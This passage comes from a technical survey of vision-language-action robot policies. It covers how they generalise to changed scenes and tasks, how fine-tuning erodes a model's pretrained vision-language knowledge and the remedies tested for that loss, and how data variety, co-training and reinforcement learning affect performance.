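On average, π0 failed to approach the right object in about 15 of 100 attempts. It approached the object but didn't grasp it in another 30, and grasped it but didn't finish the task in another 24. So most failures came after the robot had approached the right object. This is a lenient measure, because the gripper only has to pass near the object once. Even so, Octo, a much smaller model without a VLM backbone, approached the right object in only 32% to 42% of attempts, which suggests that the backbone helps the robot move towards the right object.

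Models could be misled by an object that matched a word in the instruction but wasn't the target. π0 could usually find a carrot when told to pick up "rabbit's favorite vegetable", but it often went for the wrong object when a toy rabbit was also on the table. Every model in this comparison often chose wrongly when asked for orange juice with an orange nearby.

Pretraining on many robots did not help here. A version of π0 that started from the VLM and trained only on BridgeV2 completed 48.9% of attempts, compared with 30.4% for the version that Physical Intelligence had already trained on other robots' data.

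### Telling perception, language and motor failures apart

Suppose someone asks a robot to put a mug in the dishwasher, and a glass stands beside the mug. If the gripper moves to the mug but closes a centimetre to one side, the robot has found the right object but failed at motor control. If it picks up the glass neatly and puts it in the dishwasher, the robot has moved well, but the policy has used the words or the picture incorrectly.

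Changing one input at a time can separate language failures from perception failures. If the robot takes the glass no matter which object the person names, the failure is in language. If it is asked for the mug and takes it in ordinary light, but takes the glass in low sun, the failure is in perception. When the gripper goes to an empty part of the counter, moving the mug and trying again can help identify the cause. A gripper that returns to the same spot is probably repeating a memorised movement, whereas one that lands slightly to one side of the mug each time may be misjudging the distance.

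The categories overlap in practice. Fang and colleagues found that success at grasping the same object could vary by up to 40 points when they changed only the object it had to be placed on. The grasp should be identical, so the new target must somehow have affected the movement. Moving the camera also falls into more than one category, because the policy has to recognise the object from a new angle and relate that view to the arm's movement.

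### Tasks missing from the training data

*Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced AGNOSTOS, a simulated test with 23 tasks that are absent from the training data. Models that need to adapt to the simulated robot train on 18 other tasks, with 200 demonstrations per task. Thirteen of the test tasks share an object or a type of movement with the training tasks, and the other ten share neither.

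According to Zhou, Ye and colleagues, π0 succeeded in 17.5% of attempts overall and OpenVLA in 13.6%. π0 averaged 21.7% on the thirteen partly familiar tasks, but its scores ranged from 85.3% on a task with a fridge to 1.3% or less on five others. It averaged about 12% on the ten completely new tasks, mostly because it completed one task with a USB device in 97.3% of attempts. The new-task scores therefore depend heavily on whether the movement resembles one the model can already make.

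A text-only approach by Zhou, Ye and colleagues did better. They gave a language model written examples from the training tasks, including the coordinates of the objects and the gripper, and had it write the movements for a new task. A 72-billion-parameter model succeeded in 30.1% of attempts, and a 7-billion-parameter version in 23.5%. *Decompose and Recompose* (2026) reports that the smaller version averaged 28.6% on the partly familiar tasks and 16.9% on the completely new ones. The comparison favours the language models, because the simulator gave them the exact positions of the objects, whereas the VLAs had to find the objects in images.

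### The same kinds of change on a real robot

All these tests use simulated images, which differ from photographs in texture, lighting and detail. A VLA might fail on them for reasons that would not matter in a real kitchen. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though SimplerEnv was designed so that performance in simulation would match performance on real robots.

Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on a real arm at a toy sink. Their taxonomy, STAR-Gen, divides possible changes into 22 kinds. They applied 13 of these to four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright, which gave 55 altered conditions in addition to the original four. They tested OpenVLA, a smaller related model called MiniVLA, and a reimplementation of π0 five times in each condition, for a total of 885 attempts. All three models had been trained on BridgeV2 and on 10 or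 50 demonstrations of each task at this sink.

The models did poorly under most kinds of change. They did better with purely visual changes than with those that required new movements, although a new camera angle caused serious trouble, as it did in LIBERO-Plus. They were also mostly poor at following altered instructions, even though their backbones contain language models. Five attempts per condition are too few to rank the models on any single change, but the general pattern makes it unlikely that simulated images explain most of the failures in simulated tests.

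Gao and colleagues then found that training OpenVLA on recordings from many robots, instead of BridgeV2 alone, raised its success from 22% to 48% on changes that affect both the picture and the movement, such as a new object position. The extra data did not significantly improve performance with new camera angles or objects of a different shape. With a larger language model in the backbone, success on altered instructions rose from 18% to 35%, but this difference could be due to chance.

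A further 390 attempts used a two-armed robot and longer tasks, such as folding a dress. Gemini Robotics On-Device, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, consistently did better than π0 and a policy without a VLM. The Gemini model could still follow an instruction translated into another language, which the other two almost never managed.

### Narrow training and newer models

Another objection is that the LIBERO results concern models fine-tuned on very little data. If the training recordings always show a scene from the same angle, they don't teach the model to handle other angles. Fei and colleagues tested this by training OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings of altered LIBERO scenes. Its success rate with changed camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, which strongly supports the objection, but with new starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The additional recordings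 came from the same process that generated the test scenes, so the results show that a model can learn to handle changes the developers thought of, but not that it will handle others.

Newer models hold up better on LIBERO-Plus, some without additional training on altered scenes. On the final version of the test, which has 10,030 tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scores 69.6%. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1% for a model that receives a structured demonstration as part of its input. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt.

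The improvements are uneven, as three other models from 2026 show. All three were tested without additional training on LIBERO-Plus.

| Model | Overall | New camera view | New starting pose | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leap-VLA* (2026) | 69.2% | 77.2% | 68.4% | 53.5% |
| *PLaW-VLA* (2026) | 72.7% | 41.5% | 73.5% | 93.1% |
| *NF-VLA* | 72.6% | 57.0% | 53.8% | 96.9% |

These models have similar overall scores but quite different weaknesses. Two of them handle new starting poses much better than any model from 2025 did, so difficulty with new poses doesn't seem to be inherent in VLAs. Specialised designs can also nearly remove the effect of camera position. On RoboTwin, another simulated test, unfamiliar camera positions lowered the score of π0.5 by 16 points and that of the model in *VersaCamVLA* (2026) by less than one.

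LIBERO-Plus scores may become a less reliable guide to generalisation, as LIBERO scores have. VLANeXt's developers tried many designs and chose the combination that scored best on LIBERO-Plus, so its score may overstate how well it would handle other changes. π0.5 also struggled with changes in the November 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues, where its success rate fell from 97.0% to 62.7% on average, and that of GR00T N1.7 fell from 95.0% to 57.4%. Blurred images harmed both π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, and the strongest motion blur reduced their success rates almost to zero.

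Part of that fall may have little to do with the severity of the changes. One model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% of its usual success at all three levels of motion blur. If blur alone caused the drop, success should have fallen further as the blur increased. The averages in LIBERO-MOR are therefore harder to interpret than the large differences between kinds of change.

### Changes a home may never produce

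Few people will move a robot's camera 75 degrees around the room or type "xxx" as an instruction. Many home robots have cameras fixed to the body, but someone may still knock one out of position or replace it, so *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests changes to the hardware setup. Nonsense instructions are useful only for diagnosis. Moved objects, partly hidden objects and unfamiliar wording, however, are common in homes. Of all the changes Chen and colleagues tried, hiding part of the camera's view reduced success the most, leaving the seven models with an average of only a third of their usual success rate.

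A test that changes one factor can identify what breaks a policy, but the overall score also depends on how often each change appears in the test. Ten of the 22 changes in LIBERO-MOR affect the camera images, so they make up 45% of the average. The proportions would be different in a family's home, and none of these tests measures how often such changes happen there. If the arm started in an unfamiliar pose in 5% of attempts and nothing else changed, OpenVLA-OFT's results would imply a success rate of about 94%, compared with about 67% if it did so in half of attempts.

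## Experiments on what fine-tuning does to pretrained knowledge

A policy that ignores its instructions may have lost the VLM's pretrained knowledge, or it may retain that knowledge but not use it to move the arm. The first problem is called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a network learned earlier. Experiments have found signs of both problems, which need different repairs. A robot that bleaches a shirt despite a "do not bleach" symbol has to relearn the symbol if it can no longer recognise it. If it still recognises the symbol, it needs a better connection between its knowledge and its movements.

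### Image questions before and after robot training

The simplest test is to ask a model questions about pictures before and after it trains on robot data. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) did this with the 4-billion-parameter VLM Qwen3-VL on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The model's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot recordings alone. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5 with PaliGemma, the VLM it is built on. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, accuracy was 53.8% for PaliGemma and 8.2% for π0.5. On questions about the state of objects in robot scenes, accuracy was 44.4% for PaliGemma and 8.8% for π0.5.

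A score near zero on POPE probably means that the model has stopped giving usable answers, because a model that had forgotten everything and guessed would still score about 50%. Training on movements alone gives the model no practice in answering questions, so its text output can break down even if it still recognises what is in the picture. When Aissi and colleagues asked π0.5 for captions, it wrote fragments such as "Kitchen pan", which at least named things in the scene.

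*ChatVLA* (2025) introduced "spurious forgetting" for this loss, a term that suggests some of it is only apparent. The paper compared training on robot recordings alone, on recordings with written reasoning added, and on recordings mixed with image-and-text data. After training on robot recordings alone, the model lost its ability to converse and answer questions. Mixing in image-and-text data made robot control much worse. ChatVLA therefore uses separate parameters for the two kinds of data in part of each layer and shares the attention layers between them.

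Co-training does not reliably prevent the loss either. In the TwinBrainVLA experiment, Qwen3-VL's abilities still deteriorated when half the training data were image questions. π0.5's developers co-trained it on web data, yet *Actions as Language* (2025) found that it did much worse than other models on most sets of image questions. That paper's own model, which expresses movements in ordinary language, kept its question-answering ability. The paper attributes this mainly to the use of LoRA.

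LoRA is not sufficient to preserve pretrained knowledge, though. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) also used LoRA, on a VLM with half a billion parameters. Ordinary behaviour cloning still removed 94% of the model's accuracy on GQA, another set of image questions, within 10,000 training steps.

### Answering by moving an object

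A household robot may not need to answer in words, so two studies with Nikita Kachaev as first author had robots answer by moving an object. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that had to put a carrot on one of several picture boards, following an instruction that might name the yield sign or the odd number. The carrot always started where the arm could grasp it reliably. The researchers compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the VLM it was built on, which was shown the same scenes and asked whether a given board was there and where.

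| Concept | Prismatic, answering in words | OpenVLA, placing the carrot |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69% | 69% |
| Odd and even numbers | 45% | 43% |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% |
| Weather symbols | 62% | 32% |
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% |

OpenVLA did as well as Prismatic on colours, which help a robot choose the right object and are common in robot recordings. It did much worse than Prismatic on most of the symbols, which rarely appear in such recordings. The comparison is inexact because Prismatic answers in text while OpenVLA controls a robot, and a placement can fail for mechanical reasons. But every concept required the same movement, so mechanical failures alone would have lowered the colour score too.

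Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, extended the idea to seven VLAs and nine VLMs. Their test, Act2Answer, has 1,720 two-choice questions adapted from existing VLM tests, in 12 categories that include counting, telling the time, emotions and celebrities. Two pictures lie on a simulated table, and the robot has to put a cube on the one that answers the question. Each question runs twice, for a total of 3,440 episodes. The pictures are swapped the second time, so a robot that always chooses the left picture scores 50%.

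The VLAs did well on simple visual concepts but fell further behind the VLMs they came from in categories that depend on richer knowledge. The test is fairly lenient because the researchers left out long instructions and pictures with details too small for a VLA's low image resolution. VLAs whose training included questions about images tended to retain more knowledge. This is weak evidence that the questions were the cause, since the comparison covers only seven models, which also differ in other ways.

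### What remains inside the network

Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activity in each layer of the VLAs to predict which picture was correct. The answer was easiest to detect in the middle layers and harder to detect in the upper ones. It could be present even when the arm chose the wrong picture. Some knowledge therefore survives robot training without affecting the arm's movements, although a classifier may pick up information that the policy cannot use.

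General visual features also held up fairly well in the carrot study. A classifier that used OpenVLA's features recognised 79.9% of images from 100 categories before fine-tuning on a specific set of tasks, and 77.5% afterwards. OpenVLA had completed its robot pretraining before the first measurement, so the drop reflects only the second round of training. A separate comparison with Prismatic, the original VLM, was less encouraging. Prismatic's internal representations of cups, bottles and knives formed separate groups in a plot, while OpenVLA's overlapped.

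Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, tracked a similar collapse during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned π0 on LIBERO for 30,000 steps and examined it at the start and every 5,000 steps. Each time, they took the features π0 used for movements in layer 10 of 18 and trained small networks to match them with the right instruction, as encoded by a separate language model. They trained these networks on eight tasks from each LIBERO suite and tested them on the other two.

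Matching accuracy was 62.74% before fine-tuning. It dropped sharply early on, partly recovered, then declined again. In plots of the features, the clusters for different tasks were clearly separate at the start but later merged.

Success on ordinary LIBERO tasks rose almost throughout the same training run. Success on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the tasks, rose and then fell, much as the matching accuracy did. Over the six checkpoints after the start, LIBERO-PRO success and matching accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.943, meaning that they ranked the checkpoints in the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Six points from one training run cannot show that the lost structure caused the failures, since overfitting could have lowered both measures. Still, the result suggests that a team that picks the checkpoint with the best LIBERO score may get one that performs worse than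 another checkpoint when the tasks change.

Robot skills may be less vulnerable to forgetting than web knowledge. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that VLAs trained on one set of tasks after another tend to retain the earlier ones. This does not necessarily contradict the other studies, because remembering an earlier robot task is different from remembering what a traffic sign means.

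### Why training on movements does the damage

The behaviour-cloning loss measures only how well the policy predicts movements. If the demonstrations come from a kitchen without traffic signs, losing the ability to recognise them does not raise the loss. Training will therefore make a parameter change that ruins this ability if the change also makes the predicted grip slightly more accurate. The loss on the original web data would have penalised the change, but fine-tuning does not use that data.

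An action expert can add to the problem. Training adjusts the VLM's parameters θ according to the gradient, which describes how a small change in each one would affect the loss L:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂v) × (∂v/∂h) × (∂h/∂θ)

Here h is the set of features the VLM passes to the action expert, and v is the expert's output. The middle factor depends on the expert's weights, which are random at first, so the earliest updates change the VLM's features to suit a network that cannot yet control the arm.

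Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that the shortage of varied instructions in robot data makes these gradients more harmful, because a new action expert soon learns to predict movements from the picture alone. Its gradients then push the VLM towards the same shortcut.

The random action expert cannot be the whole explanation. OpenVLA predicts movements as tokens and so has no action expert, but it still lost much of Prismatic's pretrained knowledge. π0-FAST, a version of π0 that also predicts tokens, scored 9.9% on VQAv2 in the tests by Aissi and colleagues, about the same as π0.5. Training on narrow data with an objective that covers only movements is evidently enough to remove much of a model's pretrained knowledge.

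### Keeping action gradients away from the VLM

Freezing the VLM preserves all its pretrained knowledge but often makes the policy perform worse. π0 and π0.5 did badly with a frozen VLM in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. When Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues froze only OpenVLA's vision encoder, the success rate fell to between 1% and 5% on every altered task they tried.

Knowledge Insulation, which Physical Intelligence published in 2025 and used for π0.5, is a compromise. The VLM keeps learning by predicting tokens, using questions about images and robot recordings whose movements are written as FAST tokens. The action expert trains at the same time, but the training program blocks its gradient from reaching the VLM, so the VLM adapts to the robot only through the kind of loss it was pretrained with.

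Training with an ordinary action expert damaged the VLM. Stopping the expert's gradients from reaching the VLM and co-training on image-and-text data sped up training and improved generalisation. He and Xu consider this the clearest controlled result on the subject. The protection doesn't necessarily last, since the π0.5 that Aissi and colleagues tested could hardly answer questions about images.

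Dalal and colleagues built their own version of Knowledge Insulation on a small VLA, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that training on general image questions competes with learning the details of a specific task. This is limited evidence against the original method, because Physical Intelligence used it to train much larger models on much more robot data, and because Dalal and colleagues were proposing a competing method.

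### Penalising drift from the original VLM

Their rival method, Anchor-Align, lets the VLM change but penalises it for moving too far from where it started. A frozen copy of the original VLM processes the same images and instructions during training. The loss has three parts:

L = L_action + 0.05 L_anchor + 0.02 L_align

L_action is the usual loss on movements. L_anchor is the average squared difference between the trained VLM's features and the frozen copy's, over all 24 layers.

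L_align connects movements to words. For each stretch of a demonstration, a program averages the gripper's movement, finds the main direction and labels it "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" or "backward". It skips stretches in which the gripper barely moves. The VLM then learns to predict the word from the same image and instruction that it uses to choose the movement. The frozen copy and the word prediction are used only during training, so they don't slow the robot down.

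The table gives average success with each part of the method and with the alternatives. The LIBERO-PRO tests here cover reworded instructions, replaced objects and swapped positions, but not new tasks.

| Training method | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour cloning | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Frozen VLM | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Knowledge Insulation, as rebuilt by Dalal and colleagues | 48.5% | 72.4% |
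| Direction words only | 65.9% | 88.6% |
| Anchoring only | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Anchor-Align (both) | 71.9% | 90.3% |
| Both, with the direction words shuffled | 61.4% | 84.9% |

Anchor-Align kept about 65% of the original VLM's accuracy on GQA, compared with 6% for ordinary behaviour cloning. Each part of the method helped on its own. When the movement labels were shuffled in training, so that every forward movement was labelled "right", for example, the whole gain disappeared even though the anchoring was still in place. The content of the labels therefore matters, and wrong labels can evidently undo the benefit of anchoring. On tests with swapped object positions, success rose from 2.3% to 22.6%, but the robot still failed in most attempts.

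Dalal and colleagues trained policies on a real robot arm to put a green mug on a plate, then asked for a pink mug in the same scene. The policy trained with ordinary behaviour cloning picked up the green mug in 90% of 20 attempts. The Anchor-Align policy picked up the pink mug every time, but placed it on the plate in only 40% of attempts. The instruction never varied in training, so neither policy could have learned to follow the colour from the action loss alone.

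Xu, Shi and colleagues use a frozen model trained on videos of people handling objects as the reference, instead of a copy of the VLM. They split the features for each movement into two parts, one that must match the frozen model's encoding of the instruction and one that keeps the details of the movement. On a real two-armed robot, this raised π0's average success rate under five kinds of change from 49.5% to 71.0%. With unseen combinations of familiar objects and destinations, the success rate rose from 30% to 60%.

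It is less clear that these gains come from preserving knowledge. Success on the fruit-moving task also rose under unchanged conditions, from 75% to 92.5%, so much of the improvement was not specific to unfamiliar conditions. The method also raised the average success of GR00T N1.6 in simulation from 59.7% to 65.3%, although GR00T's VLM was frozen throughout and could not have lost any pretrained knowledge. Organising the movement features by task therefore seems to help even when it isn't preserving knowledge.

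### Training the action expert first

APT (action expert pretraining) addresses the problem of starting with a randomly initialised action expert. The first stage freezes the VLM and trains half of the action expert's layers to predict movements from images alone, using half of the robot data. The expert thus learns p(a | v), the term in Bayes' rule for the probability of an action given the visual input.

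In the second stage, engineers insert the remaining layers between the existing ones, start giving the model the instructions, and train the whole model on all the data. A learned number between 0 and 1 controls how much of each VLM layer's output enters the action expert, so that language doesn't suddenly disrupt what the expert has learned. The engineers then fine-tune the model as usual for a particular set of tasks.

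Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested the design on a simulated pick-and-place task with random layouts and camera angles. The table shows success rates for four versions of their model.

| Action expert pretrained first | Action gradients reach the VLM | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| No | No | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
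| Yes | No | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Yes | Yes | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

Pretraining the expert helped in every column. Blocking the gradients made little difference on its own, except that it lowered success with new containers. These versions had no image questions or movement tokens to train on, so blocking the gradients froze the VLM and tested only part of Knowledge Insulation. π0.5, which had the full method, scored 84%, 70%, 86% and 50%. Once the expert was pretrained, letting its gradients reach the VLM did no obvious harm, as expected from the explanation based on random weights.

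On a real robot, with new objects, containers and surroundings, APT succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 16. The largest difference came when one prompt combined two familiar tasks, such as putting tea in a box and then moving a pepper to a plate. APT still did well, but π0.5 almost always failed, often by trying to put everything in the box, although it could follow the same instructions one at a time. The two models also differ in their VLMs and training data, so the simulated comparison is better evidence for the method itself.

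### Merging the weights after training

Aissi and colleagues repair a finished VLA by blending its weights with those of the original VLM. For each layer, they subtract the VLM's weights from the VLA's to get the change Δ that robot training made. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits Δ into simple patterns ordered by size. Each pattern then gets its own coefficient:

θ_merged = θ_VLM + Σ αₖσₖuₖvₖᵀ

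The product uₖvₖᵀ is the kth pattern, and σₖ is its size. The coefficient αₖ runs from 0, which removes that part of the change, to 1, which keeps all of it. Training adjusts only these coefficients, about 380,000 for a model of 3 billion parameters, so that the merged model produces captions like the VLM's and robot actions like the VLA's.

For π0.5, this raised accuracy on VQAv2 from 8.2% to 48.7%, close to PaliGemma's 53.8%. Average success on three LIBERO suites hardly changed, at 90% compared with 91%. The repair worked less well for π0-FAST, which regained 28.9% on VQAv2 and lost about nine percentage points on each LIBERO suite.

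Coarser blending failed. With one coefficient per layer, π0.5 recovered to 38.2% on VQAv2 but succeeded in only 3% to 6% of LIBERO attempts. Keeping 90% of every change in π0-FAST reduced its success rate to between 5% and 17% without restoring its ability to answer questions. The movement skills seem to be spread over many small patterns. Aissi and colleagues had to keep at least the 1,024 largest patterns in each layer to get above 90% on LIBERO.

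The merged π0.5 can answer image questions and control an arm with one set of weights. This does not show that π0.5 had kept the VLM's knowledge before merging, since merging puts some of the VLM's original weights back. Aissi and colleagues have not tested the merged model outside the training distribution, so there is no evidence yet that it does better on new tasks.

### Whether retained knowledge helps with new tasks

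Retaining pretrained knowledge is not enough for a model to succeed at robot tasks. In the experiments by Dalal and colleagues, the frozen VLM kept all its accuracy on image questions but had the lowest LIBERO-PRO score. Ordinary behaviour cloning scored much higher, even though it lost nearly all of that accuracy.

Task success can also improve without the model recovering much of its pretrained knowledge. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues added a loss that kept features in OpenVLA's middle layers close to those of a frozen vision model. In simulated tests, average success rose from 53% to 61% with new objects and instructions, and from 66% to 72% with new textures and backgrounds. But on the carrot test, results improved noticeably only for colours, shapes and public information signs. Traffic signs stayed at about 28%, and weather symbols fell from 32% to 27%.

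The best evidence that retention helps comes from the kinds of mistake that became rarer. Dalal and colleagues examined the failed attempts on their single real arm. With Anchor-Align, approaches to the wrong object fell from 10 to 1, and choices of a similar-looking object, such as green grapes instead of broccoli, fell from 7 to 0. Replays of the training movement fell only from 15 to 9, and dropped objects rose from 12 to 13. The largest improvements were in choosing what to pick up, where knowledge of words and objects should help most.

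But the same method also raised success on a two-armed task, setting down a plate of tomatoes, from 5% to 100%, and that task involved no new words or objects. Retained knowledge therefore cannot account for all the gains, and the method's additional training losses must also improve motor control.

The effect of fine-tuning on pretrained knowledge is particularly hard to judge when engineers adapt a VLA to a new robot. The VLA can usually do very little on that robot before fine-tuning, which makes a before-and-after comparison difficult. The π0.5 that Skrodelis fine-tuned for a new arm followed instructions poorly, whereas *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports that its model still distinguished colours, objects and directions after adaptation to two robots.

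A different kind of training may avoid some of the loss. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. On LIBERO, π0.5 scored 22.5 points higher than this model. On LIBERO-PRO, π0.5's score fell by 43.6 points and the reasoning model's by about 12, leaving the reasoning model 8.8 points ahead. Its lead came from new tasks and swapped positions, while π0.5 remained better with reworded instructions and restyled objects. The paper suggests that the reasoning model kept its original ability to read instructions and scenes. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two systems differ in many ways.

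It is also unclear how much computing and data it takes to restore lost knowledge. He and Xu found no study in their survey that restored it under a matched budget. On Dalal and colleagues' hardware, a training step took 1.28 seconds with ordinary behaviour cloning, 1.64 with Anchor-Align and 2.50 with their version of Knowledge Insulation, which also needed 25,000 image questions. However, they compared the methods after equal numbers of steps, not equal computing time. Their experiments don't show whether a team would do best on new tasks by using Anchor-Align, by putting the extra 28% of computing time it needs into longer ordinary training, or by spending the money on more varied demonstrations.

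## Experiments on data variety and reinforcement learning

A policy may fail when the scene changes because it has only copied a demonstrator who seldom makes mistakes. If so, practice through reinforcement learning may help more than the seemingly obvious remedy of more varied demonstrations.

### One grasp, 100,000 demonstrations

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tested what the quantity of demonstrations alone can achieve. In their simulation, an arm had to grasp whichever of five objects the instruction named: an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug or a marker. To get enough demonstrations, they trained a separate agent that received the objects' exact positions, and recorded its successful grasps. They then fine-tuned SmolVLA and π0.5 on these recordings. Both models had to find the objects in camera images.

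The table shows SmolVLA's results as the objects' starting positions became less predictable, with 100 attempts per row.

| Where an object could start | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its own 4 × 6 cm region | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| In its own 8 × 12 cm region | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| In its own 12 × 16 cm region | 41% | 50% | 100% |
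| Anywhere in a 35 × 50 cm area | 2% | 12% | 4% |

The last row is for 10,000 demonstrations. With 100,000, SmolVLA succeeded in 1% of attempts according to the detailed results, or 2% according to the paper's introduction. The same increase in data raised π0.5's success rate only from 4% to 6%.

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies can still grasp but fail to connect the instruction with the right object. Their clearest evidence is a test with small regions, in which each object appeared in three of five regions during training. With object-region pairings seen in training, SmolVLA always ended near the named object and grasped it in 44% of attempts. With unseen pairings, it ended near the object in 2% of attempts and never grasped it.

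The result for fully random positions is less clear. With only one object on the table, and so no choice to make, SmolVLA succeeded in 15% of attempts. A policy with that success rate that picked one of five objects at random would succeed about 3% of the time, so finding and grasping an object must have been a large part of the problem.

The training may also have been too short to use all the data. At the default settings it drew 3.84 million samples, while 100,000 demonstrations contain about 5 million recorded moments. The team also trained only the action expert of π0.5, an approach that sharply reduced the model's success in Chand and Villa Floran's fine-tuning experiments. The study is therefore good evidence that VLAs learn shortcuts about location, but weak evidence that more data cannot help.

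### New rooms and new objects

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reached a much more hopeful conclusion, based on over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 real-robot trials. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, doing tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The team trained policies on data from up to 32 rooms, each with a different bottle or mouse, and tested them in eight new rooms with new objects.

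Performance followed an approximate power law:

1 − S = βN⁻ᵃ

S is a partial-credit score from 0 to 1, N is the number of room-object pairs in training, and β and a are constants fitted to the results. On the mouse task, the score was 0.93 with 32 pairs, and the fitted curve predicts that 0.99 would take 1,191. Those two figures imply that a is about 0.5, so four times as many pairs would roughly halve the gap between the score and 1. The curve is fitted to only six points, none beyond 32 pairs, so the prediction is a long extrapolation.

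Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair. With 16 rooms, recording several objects in each room was hardly better than recording one. The team then applied these findings to folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 88% and 90% of attempts in new rooms with new objects.

However, each of these policies did a single task and took no instructions, and the table never held a second object of the same kind as the target. Emukpere's policies had to choose between objects. Their extra demonstrations showed new arrangements of the same five objects on the same table, but no new objects or rooms.

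The two studies also trained vision differently. The scaling study fine-tuned its whole vision encoder, and freezing the encoder lowered the score on the pouring task from 0.90 to 0.00. Variety in rooms and objects clearly helps a policy do a known task in an unfamiliar place. Researchers don't yet know whether variety in tasks follows a similar law, and the team estimated that finding out would take data from thousands of tasks.

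### Adding data from other sources

Recording thousands of tasks on one robot is expensive, so many developers co-train on other data instead. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora et al., 2026), a paper mostly from the Toyota Research Institute, compares the options by training 89 policies. Each was trained on 523 hours of demonstrations of 403 tasks on the target robot. The team tested the policies in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones.

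They added each kind of data either in a preliminary phase, in the main phase alongside the robot demonstrations, or in both.

| Added data | Effect on changed scenes, new tasks and instructions |
|---|---|
| Questions about images, mainly on locating objects and spatial relations | Helped, and helped more when it continued into the main phase |
| Written descriptions of the target robot's own movements | Helped, but only the preliminary phase mattered |
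| Written descriptions of first-person human videos | Helped, especially with unfamiliar objects |
| 1,150 hours of demonstrations on other robots | Helped, mostly in the preliminary phase |
| Movement tokens inferred from videos | Helped only when data from the target robot were scarce |
| The robot's movements as FAST tokens | No gain, and worse results on new tasks |
| The robot's movements as a shorter token code | No significant gain |

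None of the added types of data significantly changed success on familiar tasks in familiar conditions, so tests limited to those tasks and conditions would not have revealed their benefits. The three most useful types all pair images with varied language. This fits the evidence that robot demonstrations contain too little language, and that a VLM fine-tuned on them alone loses some of what it learned in pretraining.

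The FAST result is surprising because Knowledge Insulation relies on FAST tokens. Lin and colleagues suspect that predicting nearly exact movements pushes the VLM towards precise control and away from general features. They got better results with FAST when they included other robots' data, so the tokens may be useful at a larger scale.

The gains from the helpful kinds of data added up. A model trained on all of them succeeded in 72.6% of attempts on eight new simulated tasks, such as picking out the red food or placing several objects in order. These tasks needed new combinations of skills but used familiar objects and surroundings. On a real two-armed robot, the model scored 69.4% for following instructions, with partial credit, averaged over familiar objects, unfamiliar objects and rephrased requests such as "the handle with soft bristles" for a brush. The paper reports these results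 as improvements of 36.4% and 45.3% over training without added data, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

The long tasks were packing a string bag, making soup from several ingredients and putting away clean dishes. They averaged 13 steps and 93 seconds. After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 demonstrations of each task, it scored 90.2% partial credit. This was well above the score of a model pretrained only on the target robot's data, which often failed at precise steps such as putting a cap on a bottle. Co-training thus made long tasks easier to learn, but the study did not test whether the robot could do one without demonstrations.

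### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator's answer with a score. The policy attempts the task, a person or program gives it a reward, and the training program makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Then the policy tries again. In a simple version, the loss for each action is

L = −A log π(a | x, i)

This is the behaviour-cloning loss multiplied by the advantage, A, which measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result from that situation. Training makes actions with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. The policy chooses these actions itself, so the training data include its mistakes and any recoveries.

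Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method, limits how much each update can change the policy, since one lucky attempt could otherwise change it too much. If the limit is 20% and an action had a probability of 0.10, for example, raising that probability above 0.12 does not further improve the training objective.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning, meaning behaviour cloning on demonstrations. They trained OpenVLA in simulation to put an object on a plate, varying the objects, positions and tables. PPO's reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it. The cloned policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion-planning program. They chose that number because performance levelled off at about 16,000 in tests with up to 64,000. The PPO policy started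 from 140 demonstrations and then practised for about 42 hours on one data-centre graphics card.

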